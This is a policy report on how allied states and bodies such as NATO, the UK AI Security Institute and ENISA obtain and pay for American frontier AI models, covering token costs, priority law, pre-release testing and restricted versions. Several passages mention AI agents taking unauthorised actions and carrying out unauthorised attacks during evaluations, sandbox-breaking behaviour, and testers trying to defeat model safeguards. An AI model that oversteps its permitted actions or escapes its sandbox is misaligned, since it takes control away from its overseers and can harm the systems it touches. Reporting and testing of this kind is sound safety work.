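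In September, a European ministry that wanted its documents to stay in Europe could not get priority access to OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charges 10% more to process data in a chosen region, and it did not offer Fast mode for the model to customers who kept their data in the EU. Microsoft offered priority only on its global service or in its American data zone. Even on European servers, the model would remain within the US government's reach, because an American company would still be running them.

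### What 300 billion tokens cost

NATO's price is unknown, but list prices give a rough idea. OpenAI did not say how many of the 300 billion tokens were input and how many were output, so the table shows the cost if all had been input and if all had been output. The cost at list prices would lie between these two figures, or below both if NATO's software reused a lot of text.

| Model | List price per million tokens, input / output | Monthly cost, all input | Monthly cost, all output |
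|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September 2026) | $4 / $20 | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber (September 2026) | $12.50 / $75 | $3.75 million | $22.5 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | $2 / $10 | $0.6 million | $3 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | $8 / $40 | $2.4 million | $12 million |

Daybreak's standard model names pointed to the two GPT-5.6 models in September. The price for Sol was promotional. The November prices come from *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

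Security work on code probably falls nearer the input end, because an agent reads much more than it writes. Providers also charge much less for input that the system has recently processed and cached. For GPT-6.2 Astra, cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens instead of $8, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If 90% of NATO's tokens were input and 80% of that input came from the cache, the monthly bill for Astra would be about $1.7 million, excluding any charge for cache storage.

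Even at $12 million a month, NATO's use would cost $144 million a year, less than a third of the $480 million that Abecassis and colleagues use as the cost of training Grok 4. NATO may also be paying much less than list price. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, enough for nearly 14 years of use at $6 million a month. It is not public whether NATO has received any of these credits.

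So money is unlikely to limit NATO's use of the models, and permission matters more. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026), OpenAI put stricter cyber safeguards on the public GPT-6.2 models and warned that they may interfere with some vulnerability research. An agency outside Daybreak could buy 300 billion tokens at public prices and still have the model refuse some of the work it bought them for.

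Computing could become the tighter limit if a whole government relied on the models. Suppose half a million officials, roughly the size of the British civil service, each used a million tokens in an eight-hour day, a modest amount for someone working with an AI agent. They would need about a billion tokens a minute during office hours, some 150 times NATO's average. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices, this would cost between $21 million and $105 million a month. A large state could afford that, but it might not find the capacity for sale at short notice. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups as ‘unprecedented’ demand* that OpenAI stopped taking new customers for its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan in September because demand for Astra was straining its systems, even though it had expanded its computing 9.5-fold since 2023. The pause shows that OpenAI can run short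 of chips when it releases a popular model, which is also when an ally would most want access, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have turned a government away.

### What a state would need in writing

A promise of "guaranteed access" is worth making concessions for only if it specifies the total number of tokens available per minute, a minimum speed for each answer, and how far use may rise above the normal level in an emergency. An annual allowance would not be enough, because a ministry could have most of its tokens left and still be unable to use them quickly enough during an attack.

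Tokens are an awkward unit for a multi-year agreement because the number needed for a given task changes from model to model. Mynavi News, citing OpenAI, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on a test of office tasks, while scoring higher. A later model might use more tokens because it reasons for longer. The parties could agree on a set of sample tasks and revise the token rate whenever a new model needs more or fewer tokens to finish them.

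They would also have to say which model the recipient gets. Naming a specific model would be a mistake, because OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra about two months after releasing it. Daybreak avoids this problem by using model names that OpenAI redirects to its latest cyber models, charged at those models' prices. A recipient state would want a similar arrangement with a deadline, such as access to each new model within a week of its first release to any American customer. It would also want OpenAI to keep the old version running for some months while the state tests the new one. OpenAI does not currently guarantee that every new model will be available even in Fast mode.

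Remedies are harder to design. When OpenAI downgrades a Fast mode request, it charges the standard rate. That is fair compensation for a company whose customers waited a little longer, but a lower price is nearly worthless to a defence agency during an attack. The agency would benefit more from a right to use computing capacity that the supplier otherwise uses for training or its own products, or from a second supplier already connected and tested.

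### Whose orders come first

The recipient would also need to know what priority its requests would have during a crisis. It could negotiate with OpenAI over whether it is served before ChatGPT users, but not in the same way over whether it is served before the US government, because US law gives the government a way to claim priority.

The Defense Production Act is a Korean War statute whose main powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them. Title I allows the President to make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and perform them before its other work. The Commerce Department's rules for industry, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, have two ratings. A company must put DO orders ahead of all unrated orders, and DX orders, which are for programmes of the highest priority, ahead of both. It must reschedule other customers' orders if that is the only way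 to deliver a rated order on time. The rules cover services as well as goods, so they could plausibly apply to computing time, although they were plainly written with factories in mind.

The US defence department is already a customer, under the terms described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). If OpenAI had promised NATO seven million tokens a minute, and the department then used the Defense Production Act to place a top-priority (DX) order that needed the same chips, OpenAI would have to serve the department first. NATO would probably get no damages, since the Act protects companies from liability for complying with it.

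The same rules could help an ally, because they let the US government give priority ratings to orders from foreign governments and international organisations. Britain can request a rating under its security-of-supply arrangement with the US defence department. A rating would put a British order for computing ahead of all unrated orders, which is more than OpenAI could promise on its own. But American officials would decide on each request, and they could still give their own order a higher rating. An ally negotiating over frontier training could reasonably ask for the rating in advance.

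### Shortage and stoppage

Reserved capacity protects a customer well against demand from other customers and partly against demand from the supplier's own products, but not against an order to suspend service. The letter that suspended Fable 5 in June would have cut off a customer with a three-year reservation as quickly as one on a monthly plan. Reserved capacity also doesn't keep queries secret, and NATO's queries could amount to a list of weaknesses in allied networks, some not yet repaired.

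Losing access would leave NATO better off than it usually leaves users of hosted models, because the flaws NATO had already fixed would stay fixed. However, NATO could no longer find new ones as quickly.

Washington would arguably find it much harder to cut off NATO than a single foreign firm. The United States is a member, an American general commands the alliance's forces in Europe, and American troops depend on some of the same networks. An order that stopped NATO's defenders from using Daybreak would weaken the United States too. Buying through the alliance could also protect a member that has fallen out with Washington, since the US government could not easily withdraw a shared service from that country alone.

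This seems right about NATO's own institutions, but it helps member states less. Commerce could put NCIA on a list of exempt organisations, like its June list for Mythos 5, and leave off the British or Danish defence ministry. That would keep the alliance's networks defended while still putting pressure on Britain or Denmark. The shared service would cover only a small part of what a state that had given up frontier training needed, and the rest of that state's government would still depend on its own agreement with Washington.

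## Early evaluation access: the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly tests American developers' new models before their public release, a privilege that neither reserved chips nor NATO membership provides. This access depends on the developers' goodwill, and the US government interrupted it in September 2026 with a request to two companies.

### What the testers receive

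The British government set up AISI in 2023, the year it hosted an AI safety summit at which governments and developers agreed on testing for new models. The institute assessed 30 models in two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. No British law requires developers to submit their models, so AISI relies on voluntary arrangements with each company. Some of these are in writing, such as the research memorandum with Google DeepMind that AISI announces on its website. Such a memorandum usually records the parties' intentions and gives neither a right to sue.

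The test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives an idea of the terms. AISI tested a pre-release version for four days, from 10 to 13 November 2026, with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published the safety document for the launch, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, so AISI finished four days before release.

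Ordinary customers cannot get a version without safeguards, and tests of the public version would mostly measure the safeguards. Testing a version without them lets AISI find out what the model would do for someone who had stolen a copy or bypassed the safeguards. AISI also tests whether it can defeat the safeguards itself. Its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model included both kinds of test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

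Black-box access would have been enough for the November test, because the model only had to read and write text while it attacked a simulated network. AISI counted the cost in tokens, as a customer of a hosted service would. A typical run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Developers have good reasons to give testers no more access than they need. Hurel and colleagues list risks including model theft, stolen passwords, and access that continues after the test ends.

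Four days is a short time for this work. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation 12 times, taking a median of 15.4 hours. One after another, the runs would have taken nearly eight days, so AISI must have run several at once. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 42.6 hours, so a single attempt would fill almost half of a four-day window. If a surprising result calls for a new experiment, the testers may have to run it after the launch.

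AISI's access is for testing what the model can do, not for the state's own work. The 12 test runs used roughly 900 million tokens, about what NATO uses in two hours in its busiest month. A British department that wants to defend its own network with the same model has to get access another way. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a post by the science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says the Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring how to use frontier models in the government's defences. The post also warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of how a model will perform.

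### The April evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a small company's network that would take a human about 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, according to a summary on the security blog AppSec Adventures, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. No model had completed the simulation before, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

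With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the finding that the model could finish at all is more certain than the 30% figure. Even a low rate would worry a defender, since an attacker who fails can often try again. The simulated network was weakly defended, so the result gives little idea of how the model would do against a well-run bank.

AISI urged organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep comprehensive logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. None of this advice was new, but British organisations now had evidence for it from a public body that does not sell AI models.

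### Mythos 5.1 and the request from Washington

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. It was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper also reported that comparable American organisations had received the model. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

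Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), likewise said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" had the model. Anthropic had not singled Britain out, but AISI's arrangement was meant to let Britain see models before other foreign users did, and this time Britain had no such priority.

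On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US President on cyber-security, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Two days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld from AISI within a month, although neither company had confirmed this.

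A senior American official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The British government publicly played down the effect, saying that AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies, and that "no country can tackle" the risks from AI "alone". Officials privately feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist, according to the *Financial Times* report, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also covered.

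It is unclear whether the request was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, says it was. The request became public more than three weeks after the release, but the White House could have made it earlier, and the official's mention of an existing policy suggests it did. AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September is harder to reconcile with that policy. Either American testers had already seen that model, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

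The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher, also citing the *Telegraph*, writes that the reversal covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Washington gave no public reason for the reversal.

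The November releases are better evidence that access had returned. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that AISI tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release. Anthropic announced the pair on 9 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), and AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra the next day. It is not publicly known whether American testers still went first.

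| Model | Release in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, including its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not, but the companies did not confirm it |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Yes, from 10 to 13 November |

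### What the knowledge is worth

A state without a frontier developer usually has to judge the next models by the developers' claims, which are partly advertising, or wait for the release. AISI gives British ministers another source of information, and its results have repeatedly shown that models were more capable than expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next models exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

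In November, GPT-6.2 Astra solved a simulation called Zero Energy. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do so, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The simulation had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-defended organisation. AISI nevertheless considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because the models may be capable of more than the test measured.

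AISI finished testing on 13 November and OpenAI released the model on the 17th, so early access gave the British government at most a few days to prepare before the launch. Everyone else learned the results when AISI published them on 1 December, two weeks after the launch. The National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as obsolete and to take outdated systems offline, but a hospital cannot replace such systems in two weeks.

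The useful warning time is longer than these dates suggest, because the public version still has safeguards. Attackers would have the capability without restrictions once an open-weight model caught up. AISI has found that two leading open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its fuller account of that work, AISI cautioned that this gap may not predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps. If the gap did hold, British organisations would have several months to act on a finding.

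But Britain would have most of those months even if AISI tested the model on the day of its release. Testing early adds a few days, whereas testing without safeguards reveals something a public subscriber might never learn. If Britain had to give up one in a negotiation, it should probably give up the earlier date. The exception is when AISI finds a fault the developer could fix before launch, because a few days may then be enough to prevent some harm.

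AISI can show a developer how a safeguard fails, but it cannot require a repair or delay the release. On 28 September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but OpenAI had already been offering the model for weeks. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute has "no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models, and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. By contrast, the US Commerce Department claimed a legal power over Fable 5, which allowed it to hold up the model in June until Anthropic trained a new filter. A British law could make testing a condition of sale, but developers might then release their models in Britain later or not at all.

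Early evaluation does not replace use of the model. A state that gave up frontier training and got only early evaluation in return would know quite precisely which capabilities it lacked. Its scientists and officials would be no better off than before, and it would have gained no extra computing or industry.

Evaluation is more useful to a state that also has hosted access, because it could reveal that a supplier had quietly degraded the service. AISI could repeat its pre-release tests on the version a ministry was using and compare the scores. Differences in safeguards would complicate the comparison, so the agreement should let AISI test the ministry's exact version at the start. If the scores later fell sharply without explanation, Britain would have specific evidence to support a complaint.

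### Ending access without an order

In June, the Commerce Department needed a letter, a legal theory and the threat of penalties to cut off Anthropic's foreign customers. Anthropic could keep Mythos 5.1 from AISI just by not sending it. A company needs no licence rule to stop early evaluation, and it breaks no contract if it never promised to provide the next model. A court would also have nothing to overturn. The company makes a new decision for each release, and having tested ten earlier models does not entitle AISI to test the next one.

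A supplier can end the arrangement in practice without refusing access, and both governments could still truthfully say that cooperation continues. For example, if AISI gets four days to test a model before its release and an American review must come first, a week's delay in that review would leave AISI testing a model already on sale.

A supplier could also have a defensible reason to withhold access. In August, AISI reported that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. On 1 October, it described the changes it had made to secure its evaluations and the work that remained. No public evidence connects these problems with the American request, but a government that wanted to restrict AISI's access could cite them, and Britain would find the objection hard to dismiss.

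If early access were withdrawn, Britain would keep AISI's staff, tests and past findings. The institute could still test open-weight models and buy ordinary access to closed ones, with their safeguards on. Its past findings would remain useful for a while as a record of how fast capabilities had grown.

Without early access, AISI's tests would lose their value sooner than its staff's skill would. Zero Energy took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI fears that at this pace models may overtake its new simulations before it has finished building them, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). AISI's test designers would also have to guess the ability of models they had not seen. AISI would keep its staff's skill only if they stayed. Some of them presumably joined to work on unreleased models, and developers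 would be glad to hire them.

### Is AISI's expertise a bargaining chip?

One argument for relying on AISI is that Britain can offer skilled testing in return for access. Developers get this testing from a body that does not compete with them, and they can use the results to support their own claims. AISI's December findings, for example, supported OpenAI's decision to put both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk. Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If he is right, American companies and officials also learn less about a model when it is withheld from AISI.

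Britain has already exchanged this expertise for cooperation with another country. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that combines Canadian research with British skill in testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists exchanges of information about frontier models, with possible staff exchanges and joint evaluations. The partnership is decent evidence that other governments value AISI's expertise, but weaker evidence about the United States, because Canada has no say over whether OpenAI or Anthropic shares its next model.

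Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a think tank, expects the advantage to disappear. He called the omission of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come" and said that any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years was "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led international network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

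Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister after the June suspension, may have made this suspicion worse. He went to the United Nations in September to propose that AISI take a leading role in AI regulation and safety, and told business leaders that he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". The White House has little reason to object to AISI as a laboratory that helps American companies find faults, but it has more reason to object if Britain presents AISI as the beginnings of an international regulator.

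Events since then count somewhat against McBride. AISI regained access within weeks and tested major models from both companies in November. The Next Web had suggested that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether the omission was an exception, and AISI did receive Mythos 5.2 in time. But it apparently did not receive Opus 5.5 in time, and two good months are only weak evidence about a two-year forecast.

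AISI could also lose its advantage without any hostility from Washington. CAISI might hire more testers, and developers can already use private organisations such as METR and Frontier Design, which both tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 alongside AISI. As these alternatives improve, Britain's help will be worth less to the people it is bargaining with. If Britain wants to trade that help for a lasting commitment, such as a minimum testing period for every new model, it would do better to ask while AISI still has more capacity than CAISI.

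## Restricted and classified versions: Project Glasswing and Claude Gov

AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards for four days, only for testing. Restricted versions give vetted organisations similar access for their own work, for as long as the developer and the US government allow it. Organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak mostly use this access to find and fix software flaws. Other versions, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, run on classified American networks.

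### How one model becomes several products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model behind different filters. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, and distillation. When one of them flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters for Mythos 5. It also planned a version for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber filters.

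Anthropic set the filters to catch many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Even so, more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered them, and the company says the model performs as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. A ministry that mostly drafts and translates would therefore gain almost nothing from the restricted version, but a team looking for flaws in the ministry's own software would trigger the filters constantly. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks with the filters on, although nobody in those tests was trying to bypass them.

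Unlike filters, refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer shows the model many requests paired with the desired replies, including refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to reply that way. To make a restricted version, the developer can train the model further on examples of helping with legitimate security work, as OpenAI did in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber. Tuning for intelligence or defence uses the same method with different examples, such as military reports or text in less common languages. The result is a separate set of weights that the developer has to test and maintain.

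When two products share the same weights, the developer can downgrade a customer by turning the filters back on. A partner moved from Mythos 5 to Fable 5 would get the same answers to most requests, and only its cyber team would lose the capabilities it had wanted access to. A supplier that wanted to pressure an ally might prefer this to a shutdown because fewer people would notice, especially if the supplier did not tell users when a filter took effect.

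Classified networks also require accreditation, in which officials approve the whole system for handling secrets. They check where the servers are, who administers them, what can leave the network and how updates come in. The US defence department clears commercial clouds for information up to Secret at Impact Level 6, and Top Secret systems need a separate approval. Accreditation lets an analyst lawfully paste in a secret report, though it doesn't make the model more capable. New models must go through the same controls, so a classified network may run an older model than the public has.

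### Who gets in

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Claude Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements first. Many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on, and the group also included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

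That figure is well above the population of Britain, so even the complete failure of a system that only British people use, such as a benefits database, would affect fewer people than the typical partner reaches. Glasswing was designed to protect widely shared software, and its criteria favour a large router manufacturer over a medium-sized ally's interior ministry.

Politics still affected the list. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial Times* report that named 14 countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The report did not name Britain, but its list was incomplete, and AISI had already tested Mythos Preview. Latent Space's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, citing unnamed sources, said the extension would also reach NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence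 partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Anthropic chose these partners after consulting the US government. Ten days later, the June suspension meant it needed the government's permission. Chatham House noted that the ban included cyber defenders from international partners, whom Glasswing was meant to equip. Commerce's list of approved American institutions then replaced Anthropic's selection. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, pointed out in a Reuters report carried by Hiru News that the list left open how developers could release updated models. After Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic and the administration went on with the planned extension, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

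The US government has since used the label "trusted partner" for companies that receive the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and the programme as poorly understood. Even allies that qualify may have to wait, because under arrangements that Hiru News also describes, developers offer their most capable models to the US government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. A month is a long head start in cyber defence, and it would come when the model is new and its advantage is greatest.

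Daybreak works similarly, with OpenAI vetting the applicants. It offers more than one level of access and charges more for its specialised cyber model, whereas Anthropic charges the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5. OpenAI also seems to have been quicker to admit European public bodies.

### The EU's five months of talks

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, a place in Glasswing in early June, but ENISA did not yet have active access to Mythos. The EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The suspension stopped everyone's access ten days after the offer became public.

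European politicians had been pressing for an agreement since spring. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the European Commission asking that ENISA get the model. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. On 2 August, the Commission began to gain enforceable powers under the EU's AI Act over the most capable general-purpose models, and it said it would seek access if necessary. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports these events and the Commission's confirmation on 10 September that the tests had begun.

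ENISA had waited five months from Anthropic's first announcement of Mythos, but it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. It is unclear whether the political pressure helped. The Commission has not said, and the security preparations and the American suspension could account for much of the delay. Regulation may also have contributed to the delay. Euronews (2026) reported that leading developers had favoured testing by AISI because it has no regulatory power. A developer might hesitate to give a model to any EU agency, even though the Commission's AI Office, rather than ENISA, enforces the AI Act.

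The AI Act may give the EU some leverage that Britain lacks, but the power to examine a model for risks does not include a right to use it for defence. If the Commission compelled a developer to submit a model for evaluation, ENISA could not assume that it was then allowed to use the model to scan the EU's own networks.

The model ENISA received was also no longer the newest. Like AISI, the agency did not have Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine. The Next Web reported that neither the Commission nor Anthropic disclosed which safeguards were active in the version ENISA was testing. That leaves some doubt about whether the agency received the full restricted version or something closer to what the public could buy.

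### What the partners found

By Anthropic's own count, Glasswing's initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, an average of about 200 per partner. Flaws with the same severity rating can differ greatly in practical importance.

ENISA's results are smaller and easier to inspect. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the agency, working through Daybreak, used an OpenAI model to analyse the code of one EU project and found four flaws, one of them high-risk. The high-risk flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking security flaws. The program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link, so an attacker could reuse the link to reset the password and take over the account. The developers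 have since fixed all four flaws. In September, Poland's computer emergency team, also with help from OpenAI's models, published six flaws in MikroTik router software after checking each suspected flaw on real equipment.

These checks and the repairs take skilled people's time. ENISA's 2026 survey found that 45% of the companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). A state that gets a restricted model but has too few engineers to act on its findings may end up with a long list of unfixed weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

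An ally also gets some of the benefit without being admitted. Glasswing's partners may share their findings outside the programme, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, and when Microsoft fixes Windows, a hospital in Leeds receives the same update as one in Ohio. Direct access therefore matters most for code that no American vendor maintains, such as a government's own tax or defence systems. The MikroTik case is in between, since the manufacturer is Latvian but people use its routers worldwide.

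### Claude Gov and who may receive it

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models exclusively for US national security customers, some of whom were already using them on classified networks. The company said these models refused less often when given classified material, understood intelligence and defence documents better, and were stronger in important languages and in analysing cyber-security data. An ordinary model may decline to summarise a document marked Top Secret because it cannot tell from the text whether the user is an analyst or a leaker.

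Other developers' models reach the same kind of network through cloud companies. In 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4 on a cloud that had no internet connection and served American intelligence agencies, and Google has clearance to run its Gemini models at the Secret and Top Secret levels. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified work in February 2026.

Claude Gov's published terms do not include allies. An allied agency might have an unannounced copy, since intelligence services seldom disclose their tools, but a state negotiating over frontier training could not rely on that. It would have to ask for access explicitly, and whether the US government could agree would depend partly on what the developer had used to tune the model.

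American agencies put release markings on classified documents to show which countries may see them. NOFORN means no foreign national may see the document. REL TO, followed by a list, means only the listed countries may see it, and "REL TO USA, FVEY" covers the Five Eyes. When an official combines material from several documents, the new document can go only to countries that appear on every list. One NOFORN passage makes the whole document NOFORN unless the document's author removes the passage or the originating agency agrees to release it.

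Agencies wrote these rules for documents, but they would probably apply them to weights in much the same way. If a developer tunes a model on one report releasable to all the Five Eyes and another releasable only to Britain and Australia, the tuned model could go to Britain and Australia but not to Canada or New Zealand. If the developer adds a single NOFORN report, the model could not go to any of the four. An official can black out a restricted paragraph in a document, but tuning spreads a report's influence over billions of weights, and nobody can reliably find and remove it afterwards. Caution is reasonable because models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word.

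A developer can tune a model for classified work without using classified material. If it used only public or invented examples, the weights might contain no secrets, and release to an ally would then depend on export rules and the developer's consent. Agencies can also keep secret reports in a separate database and have the software add the relevant ones to each question, leaving out those the user is not authorized to see. An ally that wants a classified version should ask for one tuned on releasable material from the start, because removing secrets from a model later is much harder. The release permission would need to name France separately because it is not in the Five Eyes.

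### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Release markings show what the supplier state permits. The developer may also set conditions, and Anthropic's led to a dispute with the US government in early 2026.

Anthropic had held a defence department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exceptions.

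The company argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and could endanger soldiers and civilians. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The department replied that it did not intend to do either, that existing law was the proper limit, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Its lawyers later argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic answered that it could not do so once the model was running on a classified network.

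On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as defence six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

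The break was only partial, as the US government evidently still wanted the supplier's best model for cyber defence after declaring the company a risk. Techzine mentioned reports that the Pentagon was using Mythos to find and repair flaws in government systems. Tech Observer, relaying Axios, quoted an official who said that talks were progressing with the White House but not with the defence department.

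The dispute shows that a developer, as well as the US government, can veto an ally's use of a model. A British defence ministry that wanted Claude for a disputed purpose would need both the US government and Anthropic to agree, and it would have less influence over Anthropic than the Pentagon did. The developer's veto is easier to escape because an ally could change developers, as the Pentagon did when it reached an agreement with OpenAI on the day of its break with Anthropic. However, OpenAI says its terms also exclude mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons.

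Anthropic's exceptions do little to protect an ally's citizens. The ban on mass surveillance covered Americans, and the company said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work. France would therefore have no assurance that the United States was not using the same model to analyse French communications.

The six months are also a useful benchmark for notice periods. If the US defence department needed up to six months to replace a model it no longer wanted, a smaller ministry with fewer engineers would probably need at least as long.

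### What a restricted version is worth to an ally

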